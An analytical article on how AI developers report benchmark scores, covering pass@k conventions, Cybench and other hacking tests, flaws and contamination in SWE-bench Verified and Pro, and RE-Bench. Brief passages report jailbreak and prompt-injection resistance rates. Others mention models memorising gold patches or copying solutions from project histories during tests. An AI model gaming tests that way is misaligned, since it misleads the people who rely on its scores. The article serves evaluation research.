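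Safeguards need to resist every attempt, since an attacker needs only one success. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. For prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to redirect a model, OpenAI instead reports the model's average success rate per query. That average rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attacks were independent, this increase of less than four percentage points would raise the chance of resisting 50 in a row from about 15% to 90%.

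Success in every attempt can also be evidence of a dangerous capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. On this range, pass@1, pass@12 and success in every attempt all give GPT-6.2 Astra 100% and Sol 0%, so the choice of convention does not affect the comparison. Even so, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

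### Reporting the whole curve

Different values of k are relevant to different attackers, so the most useful report would show pass@k for every k the data allow. This would need no additional testing, because anyone who has run 16 attempts at each task can calculate every value from pass@1 to pass@16 with the same formula. For example, OpenAI could have published pass@1 alongside pass@12 for its capture-the-flag challenges.

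A pass@k curve would also let readers compare companies that prefer different headline numbers. If one company reports only pass@1 and another only pass@12, their scores can't be validly compared, but two curves from 16 attempts each can be compared at every k from 1 to 16. A steep curve means that the model solves many more tasks when given more attempts, while a flat one means that it solves a task on the first attempt or not at all.

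OpenAI already plots its jailbreak results this way, with the model's success against the number of attacks. For SRE-Bench, it gives two points on the curve, pass@1 and pass@4. For ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, it instead plots success against the number of tokens the model produces. These plots help account for differences in the size of attempts, but they do not show how success changes with repeated attempts.

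The pass@k curve cannot extend beyond the number of attempts, and it is noisiest at its right-hand end, because pass@16 from 16 attempts depends on a single pass-or-fail result for each task. Some tests also take too much time and supervision to repeat many times. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours, and experts had to supervise it. For such tests, a plain count like AISI's "7 of 10 attempts" is enough, since readers can calculate the rest themselves. For larger benchmarks, a table of attempts and successes for each task would let outsiders calculate pass@k, the chance of success in every attempt and the error ranges without relying on the company's choice of convention.

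## Cybench results across developers, institutes and model generations

Anthropic's published score for Claude Opus 4.5 on Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking tasks, rose from 0.79 to 0.89 between February and April 2026, although the model had not changed. Both scores are pass@1, so the rise does not come from counting attempts differently. Anthropic had dropped two tasks and corrected errors in its grading. Other testers usually give fewer details about their Cybench scores, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference between two scores comes from the models.

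### How the test works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) presented a difficult hacking test that anyone could run. AISI and OpenAI already used professional-level challenges but had not released them, and the public alternatives came from contests for high-school and university students. Cybench takes its tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering, exploiting flawed programs and a miscellaneous category.

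Each task comes with a short description and some files, and often a server that the model can attack over a network. The model works in Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that includes hacking tools. It issues a command, then uses the output to choose the next one. In one web task, the files reveal a working login, and a flaw in the one-time password check lets an attacker bypass it. The model scores 1 if it obtains the exact hidden string, called the flag, and 0 otherwise.

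Cybench rates each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are more objective than the points that organisers assign before a contest, although times from different competitions are hard to compare. The rating predicted the first results well. In 2024, 73% of the tasks with times of up to 11 minutes were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a slower task without guidance.

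Guidance comes in the form of subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. The test therefore has three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of tasks solved without any subtasks.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share of tasks on which the model finds the flag after working through the earlier questions.
- Subtask performance is the average share of all the questions answered correctly.

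Cybench scores with and without subtasks can differ greatly. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of tasks unguided but answered 46.8% of the subtask questions, the highest share of the eight models in the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks unguided and six when guided by subtasks, perhaps because it had only five steps for each subtask, or by chance. Developers now generally report unguided performance.

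### Researchers, the public leaderboard and xAI

In the 2024 tests, each model had one attempt of up to 15 steps per task, and the harness kept only the last three exchanges in memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tried other harnesses, with three attempts per task, and GPT-4o's score ranged from 10% to 17.5% depending on the harness.

Later tests of the same models gave different results. On Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for Cybench, o1-preview scored 20%, twice its score in the original paper, while Llama 3.1 405B fell from 7.5% to zero. Differences in harness could explain both changes, but so could chance, because the scores come from single runs and o1-preview solved four more tasks than before.

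The Cybench website has a leaderboard, and TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense* copies the unguided scores from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 20% on that leaderboard and 17.5% at Princeton, a difference of one task. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports 35.9% for the same model. Anthropic left out three tasks and reported pass@10 on the others. Counting the three missing tasks as failures would lower the score only to about 33%, so the extra attempts probably account for most of the gap.

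xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 43% for Grok 4 and 53% for Grok 4.20, but not the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the harness. The percentages offer a weak clue. Solving 17 of 40 tasks gives 42.5% and solving 21 gives 52.5%, which round to xAI's figures, so xAI may have run the full set once per model. For Grok 4.1 Thinking, the model released between these two, LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists 39%. No whole number of tasks out of 40 rounds to 39%, so that score would have to come from an average over several runs or a different set of tasks. The apparent drop from Grok 4 is less than two tasks in any case.

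| Tested by | Model | Score | Tasks | Attempts and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 | One attempt, 15 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 40 | One attempt, 15 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | o1-preview | 10% | 40 | One attempt, 15 steps, longer answers allowed |
| Princeton HAL | o1-preview | 20% | 40 | One run |
| Princeton HAL | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 | Two runs with the same score |
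| Public leaderboard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 40 | Unguided |
| Public leaderboard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 40 | Unguided |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 37 | pass@10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 37 | pass@10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 | pass@1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 43% | Not stated | Unguided |
| LLM Stats, tester not stated | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 39% | Not stated | Unguided |
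| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 53% | Not stated | Unguided, without safeguards |

xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk, because its Cybench score does not exceed those of the leading models. The score was indeed far behind. xAI's card is dated April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a perfect score on Anthropic's version of the test. But xAI's reasoning works only if attackers can get as much help from the stronger models, and the developers of those models may restrict access or block hacking requests.

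### The tasks that Anthropic left out

Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 Cybench tasks for its February 2026 system cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and said infrastructure and time constraints kept it from running the other three. It ran 35 for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also warned that its new figures might not match earlier ones because its grader had marked some correct submissions as wrong, which is surprising because the grader only has to recognise a fixed string.

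Anthropic shows the April scores in a bar chart, and a web page titled *Cybench* gives the values as numbers. Opus 4.5 rose to 0.89, Sonnet 4.6 to 0.96 and Opus 4.6 to 1.00. These three models had 30 trials per task, while Mythos Preview had 10 and succeeded in all 350 attempts. Because these are pass@1 scores, the difference in trials does not favour any model.

Anthropic's removal of two tasks can explain at most about five points of the 10-point rise, assuming the remaining 35 tasks were all among the original 37. A score of 0.79 on 37 tasks equals about 29.2 solved tasks. If Opus 4.5 had never solved the two dropped tasks, its score on the other 35 would be 29.2/35, or 0.84. The rest of the rise must come from the corrected grading or some other change in the test.

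A score of 0.89 on 35 tasks is equivalent to 31.15 solved tasks. On the full 40-task benchmark, the model would score between 78% (31.15/40), if it failed all five missing tasks, and 90% (36.15/40), if it solved them all.

| Model | February, 37 tasks | Highest score possible from dropping two tasks | April, 35 tasks | Range on all 40 tasks, from April score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 78–90% |
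| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 84–97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 88–100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | — | 1.00 | 88–100% |

The true scores could be anywhere in these ranges, because Anthropic does not name the missing tasks. Tasks with many servers and files are harder to set up, and if they are also harder to solve, the scores on all 40 tasks would be near the lower end. The tasks are probably not broken, because Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each one to check that it could be built and solved.

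The missing tasks may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 55% on the leaderboard but 0.60 on the 37 tasks in Anthropic's cards. Counting the three missing tasks as failures would lower Anthropic's figure to 55.5%. The leaderboard's figure may therefore be Anthropic's own result recalculated for 40 tasks, although a separate test could have produced a similar score by coincidence.

Anthropic did not include Sonnet 4.5 in the April chart, so its 0.60 still comes from the old grading. The corrected score for Opus 4.5, 0.89, is 29 points higher, but the difference was only 19 points in the February figures, for which Anthropic graded both models the same way.

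### Saturation and published solutions

Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in February, when Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 and solved all 37 tasks at least once in 30 trials. In the Sonnet 4.6 system card, published the same month, Anthropic repeated a warning that it could no longer use its current cyber benchmarks to track progress. In April, it called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. Zhang and colleagues had hoped the test would stay relevant for years, but it was saturated about 18 months after its release.

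TakeoverBench's copy of the leaderboard was missing the newest models. Six months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, it still listed that model first, with 55%. Anyone relying on this page would have thought that the best models failed nearly half the tasks, although Anthropic had reported near-perfect results weeks earlier.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score but very different hacking abilities. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably on a formal version of this test. Opus 4.6 also had weaknesses that Cybench did not reveal. Anthropic combined the Cybench tasks with its own challenges, and Opus 4.6 never solved four of them in 30 trials. Those four must have been Anthropic's own challenges, since the model solved every Cybench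 task that Anthropic ran.

Models may also have seen published solutions in training. The competition organisers released detailed solutions to their challenges, and Zhang and colleagues put Cybench's code and data online. This was less of a concern in 2024, because nearly half the tasks came out after the training cutoffs of most of the tested models. But Opus 4.6 was trained on public web pages up to May 2025, nine months after Cybench's release.

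A similar benchmark, built from contests at New York University, may show the effect of memorisation. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. This evidence is not conclusive, because the 2023 challenges may also have been harder.

Testers could change the flags to stop a model from submitting one it had memorised, but the model could still remember the method or, if it had internet access, look up the solution. Anthropic and xAI do not mention internet access in their descriptions of their Cybench tests. Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the newer models also do much better on unpublished tests. Mythos Preview, for instance, was the first model to complete an outside tester's private simulated attack on a corporate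 network, which would take an expert more than 10 hours. Published solutions may still have helped on individual Cybench tasks, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

### The tests that replaced it

Developers have moved to several newer tests, but none has become standard. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and describes how each developer runs them. The main candidates to succeed Cybench are listed below.

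| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Developers with published scores | Main difficulty in comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a description | 1,507 flaws | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Some vague descriptions, near saturation |
| CVE-Bench | Break into web applications | 40 applications | OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI runs 34, xAI does not state how many |
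| ExploitBench | Build attacks on the V8 engine | 41 flaws | Anthropic, OpenAI | Different numbers of attempts |
| ExploitGym | Build attacks on V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | 898 flaws | Anthropic, OpenAI | Around a third may be impossible |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks from start to finish | 11 challenges | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Few challenges, zero scores for weaker models |

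CyScenarioBench has scores from the most developers, followed by CyberGym. ExploitBench and ExploitGym leave more room for improvement, but their scores need careful reading. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the software flaws in the benchmark allow a model to run code of its choice, which the test requires. A perfect model would therefore score around 65%, so 50% would be about three-quarters of the maximum.

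Government institutes have mostly used their own tests. AISI runs hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty and publishes average success rates. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spent a week testing Opus 4.6, including on hundreds of cyber challenges. Anthropic reports that the tests found new flaws in real software, but gives no success rate to compare with other models'.

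CVE-Bench scores can differ widely between developers. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because its models had saturated it, while xAI reported only 39.8% for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. OpenAI's use of only 34 of the 40 tasks cannot explain the gap, because a model that solved all 34 and failed the other six would still score 85%. Grok may be weaker at attacking websites, but the test conditions may also differ. OpenAI gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, and it has published results with web browsing, which might help a model find information about known flaws. xAI states that it used its own harness and switched off safeguards, but not what information or internet access the model had.

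### xAI's CyberGym chart

On CyberGym, a model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Scores rose quickly. In October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with one attempt and a spending limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no limit. The 30 attempts cost about $45, or $1.50 each, so the gain probably came more from the extra attempts than from removing the limit. By April 2026, Opus 4.6 had scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, both with a single attempt. Sonnet 4.5's published score with 30 attempts is therefore almost identical to Opus 4.6's with one.

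xAI compares Grok with its competitors in a chart in the Grok 4.6 card. It tested its own models in Grok Build, its coding harness, and took the other scores from competitors' system cards.

| Model | Reasoning effort | CyberGym score in xAI's chart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | High | 79.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | High | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Max | 78.1% |

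Using competitors' own scores is reasonable because xAI removed Grok's safeguards for this test but probably could not do the same for a competitor's model. Refusals might have lowered the scores of the public versions. Each developer also has an incentive to find a harness that suits its own model. The chart can therefore be read as a rough comparison of each company's best results.

xAI's chart is not precise enough to rank the models, whose scores all fall within 5.5 points of each other. Anthropic originally published 67% for Opus 4.6 but revised it to 74% in its card for the next Opus model, a larger change than the gap between the chart's best and worst models. Epoch AI uses the revised score. Sources also disagree about Opus 4.8, which LLM Stats lists at 78.8% instead of 78.1%. Grok 4.6 leads it by 0.9 points using the higher figure and 1.6 using the lower, and either lead could easily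 be due to chance.

xAI's chart leaves out Mythos Preview, whose score of 83.1% would have moved Grok 4.6 from third place to fourth. Grok ran at a lower reasoning effort than its competitors, which may have lowered its score. The chart still supports the broader conclusion that Grok 4.6 can reproduce known flaws about as well as models that OpenAI and Anthropic released earlier in 2026.

CyberGym may no longer distinguish such models well. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. A crash counts only if the model causes it through the described flaw, and Epoch AI considers the instructions unclear about this. Leading models cause a crash in more than 95% of cases, so many of their remaining failures may involve the wrong flaw. Clearer instructions in the harness could therefore raise a model's score without making it any better at hacking.

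xAI had a better method available. For most of the coding tests in the same card, it used results from an outside company that had tested Grok and its competitors. CyScenarioBench comes closest to this for hacking, because Epoch AI confirmed with its builder, Irregular, that the scores from different developers are comparable. It also separates some models that look similar on CyberGym:

| Model | CyberGym | CyScenarioBench |
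|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% or 78.8% | 16.6% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by only three or four points on CyberGym, but completes long attacks more than one and a half times as often. The long-attack test has so few challenges that the size of this second lead is uncertain. Claude Mythos 5 has the highest score on it that Epoch AI lists, at 36.7%, so the test still leaves plenty of room for better models. It is less useful for weaker models, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero and can't be ranked against each other.

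## SWE-bench Verified and its flaws as a shared coding test

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known coding test in developers' cards. It lost its value partly because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, whereas Cybench stopped being useful because models solved nearly all of it. OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation.

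### From a bug report to a task

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site for storing code and discussing changes to it. Each task combines an issue, in which someone reports a bug or requests a feature, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and here it includes both the fix and tests for it.

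The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It edits the code without seeing the tests or the original repair, known as the gold patch. Two groups of hidden tests then check the result. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the model solved the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they catch damage to other features. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

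This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but programmers write such tests to check one specific repair. In one task, a user complained that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". The project's programmers responded by phasing out the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose while discussing the repair. A model given only the complaint has almost no chance of producing that wording.

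To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three reviewers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3 or found another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept 500, including as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour.

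The best score for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so the improvement did not come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

### Why a coding test entered risk assessments

OpenAI built the Verified set for its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to its models' capabilities. In 2024, the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the Medium level in the framework's Model Autonomy category. Faulty tests were a safety problem because they made models look less capable than they were.

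Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified scores as an early sign that a model could automate AI research, much of which is programming. Repairing Python libraries is only a small part of AI research, so developers also use RE-Bench and other machine-learning tests.

For its risk assessment, Anthropic ran only the 45 longest tasks, the "hard subset". A model reached the threshold if it solved more than half of them (22.5 tasks) on average over ten trials. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved 21.7, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% on all 500 tasks, so mistaking one result for the other would give a very different impression of the model.

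Developers have also left out tasks that would not run on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes tests on 484 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 16 that did not run reliably, for example because they needed network access. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500.

These omissions probably matter little. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect could reach 3.2 points if a model solved every other task and none of the 16, but at least one tested model had solved 11 of them. OpenAI's smaller set of 477 tasks could affect scores more, since 75% on it could mean anywhere from 72% to 76% on all 500.

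Even small effects could change the ranking of the leading models in early 2026. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. When Anthropic added instructions to use tools more often and write tests first, Sonnet 4.6 rose to 80.2% and passed GPT-5.2. The card is also inconsistent about how many trials Anthropic averaged, giving 25 in a footnote and 10 in the text.

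### What OpenAI found in February 2026

The record on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

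The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. They import a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a working fix with another name fails before the tests can run. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. The original pull request fixed three problems, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one but failed because of the other two.

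The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three people had already reviewed each one.

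Some of the 82 tasks that OpenAI described as "extremely difficult or impossible" were evidently only difficult. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April, and Claude Opus 5 reached 96.0% in July. Opus 5 solved 480 of the 500 tasks on average, so it must have passed an average of at least 62 of the 82. A strong model may have guessed what the original programmers did, or it may have memorized their solutions during training.

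The audit also makes Anthropic's hard-subset result less reassuring. If the hard tasks were faulty at the same rate as the whole set, about seven of the 45 would be faulty. If only two were impossible, removing them would raise Sonnet 4.6's score to 21.7 out of 43, or 50.5%, which is above the threshold. A few bad tests can therefore make a model appear safely below a limit. In this case, the result had little practical effect because Anthropic was already applying the level of safeguards that the threshold was meant to trigger.

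### Models that remember the repair

Contamination is hard to avoid on SWE-bench Verified because the answers are in the public history of popular software. A model can learn them from the benchmark's files, the fixed code, the programmers' discussions or the release notes.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One involved Django, a tool for building websites, and the task's tests required a new option called "edit_only" that the issue did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added this option around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the 4.7-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in Anthropic's February comparison.

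OpenAI then looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had it question the tested model for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. One AI judge rated how much the tested model revealed about the task. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not told it too much.

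All three models recalled details of at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of a fix from a short hint. Gemini 3 Flash did the same from little more than a task's ID, and also recalled much of the task's description.

The example for Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word, but the gold patch deleted those lines, so they were part of the old code that any model sees when it attempts the task. Recalling them shows that Opus 4.5 had seen the project's code, but would have helped it much less than knowing a new function's name.

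OpenAI's examples prove that contamination exists, but they do not show which developer benefits most. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, and it gave the models different hints. It also picked models without extended reasoning and acknowledged that the models' abilities probably differed.

The amount of contamination probably differs between developers, because they collect training data at different times and filter it differently. Later data contain more discussion of the benchmark. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 on web pages up to May 2025, while Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, three months after OpenAI published several gold patches again in its audit. Anthropic tries to keep test material out of its training data but warns that some results may still be contaminated. Removing copies of the benchmark is not enough, because the projects themselves also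 contain the repaired code and are useful for training coding models.

A model can also find the answer during the test. The project folder may contain a history of later changes, including the gold patch. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. A developer that does neither could report a higher score for the same model.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, drawn from actively maintained projects. Each task also includes a list of requirements, added to give models details that the hidden tests check. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February because the company's search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

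The recommendation met an objection the next day in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with Claude's help. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. One task required letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supplied an email address anyway. In another task, the original programmers had made a mistake that they corrected only later, so the tests expected the wrong answer and would fail a model that did what the task asked.

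OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks, after the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then inspected these tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

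The estimate could be too low, since the other 445 tasks went through only the automated filter. But a commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put the share at 4.1%.

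OpenAI had a competitive interest in this result because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, far behind the 80.3% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

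### Where the scores appear now

Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified from its risk assessments before dropping it from its general coding tests. The February card for Sonnet 4.6 still included the benchmark's hard subset under AI research risk. By July, Anthropic reported Verified and SWE-bench Pro only among Opus 5's general capabilities. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still listed Pro there but no longer listed Verified.

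The table combines scores collected by R&D World (2026) with those in the Opus 5 card. It has no Verified score for either of OpenAI's newer models because of OpenAI's own decision. The table also includes DeepSWE, a newer set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | 68.8% |
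| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 58.6% | — |

The testers and conditions may differ between the two companies' models.

### Can a flawed test still rank models?

A common defence of flawed benchmarks is that every model faces the same bad tasks. If 82 of 500 tasks are impossible for every model, one that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 75.2%, and one that solves 80% scores 66.9%. The better model still ranks first, although both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about eight.

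The defence fails if some models can pass the faulty tasks. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 sound tasks, but one has also memorised the answers to 50 faulty tasks and the other to only ten. The first scores 85.2% and the second 77.2%, although they are equally good at programming. Contamination helps more when tests are narrow, because a model trained on the repair can reproduce the function name that other models have to guess.

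The other faults can also favour some models over others. Lenient tests help models that submit incomplete repairs, and wide tests may help models that do more than the task asks. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tends to do more than asked at high effort settings, and that this lowers its score on FrontierCode, a coding test that penalises unnecessary changes. The same tendency could help it pass a task like the SymPy one.

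The scores in the table support the defence when the models compared come from one company. Anthropic's newest models score close together on all three tests, and Opus 4.8 is well behind them on each. Models from the same company are more likely to have similar training data and test conditions, so the flaws may affect them in similar ways.

The ranking between companies is much less stable. GPT-5.6 Sol trails Opus 4.8 by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Pro but leads it by 13.7 on DeepSWE. On FrontierCode, where the software company Cognition tested all the models itself, Sol leads Opus 4.8 by one point and trails Opus 5 by about six. Anthropic's models may do so well on SWE-bench Pro because of contamination, differences in test conditions, or a real advantage on that kind of task, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

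Having one organisation test every model would remove some of these problems. The Center for AI Safety ran models in a common framework for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and checked the framework by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4. SWE-bench's main leaderboard covers coding systems of all kinds, including some that make several attempts, but it also has a simpler "Bash Only" setting for comparing the models themselves. Neither approach can remove the effect of what a model remembers from training.

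In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. If Opus 4.8 still led Sol on SWE-bench Pro after the broken tasks were removed, those tasks could not be the reason for its lead. Developers that have saved their results for each task could calculate this score without rerunning the models, once they agreed on which tasks to remove.

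## RE-Bench and other machine-learning engineering tests

Machine-learning engineering tests give a model tasks from an AI researcher's job, such as speeding up a training run or repairing a damaged model. Developers use them to judge whether a model could accelerate AI research. METR's RE-Bench seems well suited to being a shared test because it has results from human experts and scores every task on the same scale. Google DeepMind based its November 2025 assessment on it, but by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were each reporting different tests, mostly built in-house.

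### How RE-Bench works

In each RE-Bench task, the solver starts with a poor solution and improves it as much as possible before time runs out. In most tasks, the solver can run the scoring code at any point to check its progress.

| Task | What the solver has to do | Run by Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster without changing the result | Yes |
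| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast low-level code for a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models | Yes |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal representations of words are scrambled | Yes |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | Yes |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without some common mathematical operations | Yes |
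| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions | No |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get an older model to solve programming problems in the language Rust | No |

The raw results come in different units, so METR converts them to a normalised score:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting solution scores 0, a strong human-written reference solution scores 1, and a solution that beats the reference scores above 1. For the two speed tasks, the result is the logarithm of the running time.

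Suppose a script initially takes 240 seconds, the reference solution cuts that to 60, and a model cuts it to 120. The model scores log(240/120) / log(240/60), or 0.5, because it halved the time once and the reference solution halved it twice. A 30-second script would score 1.5. If METR used plain seconds instead of logarithms, the 120-second script would score 0.67.

In the 2024 paper that introduced RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts made some progress in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1, in 24%.

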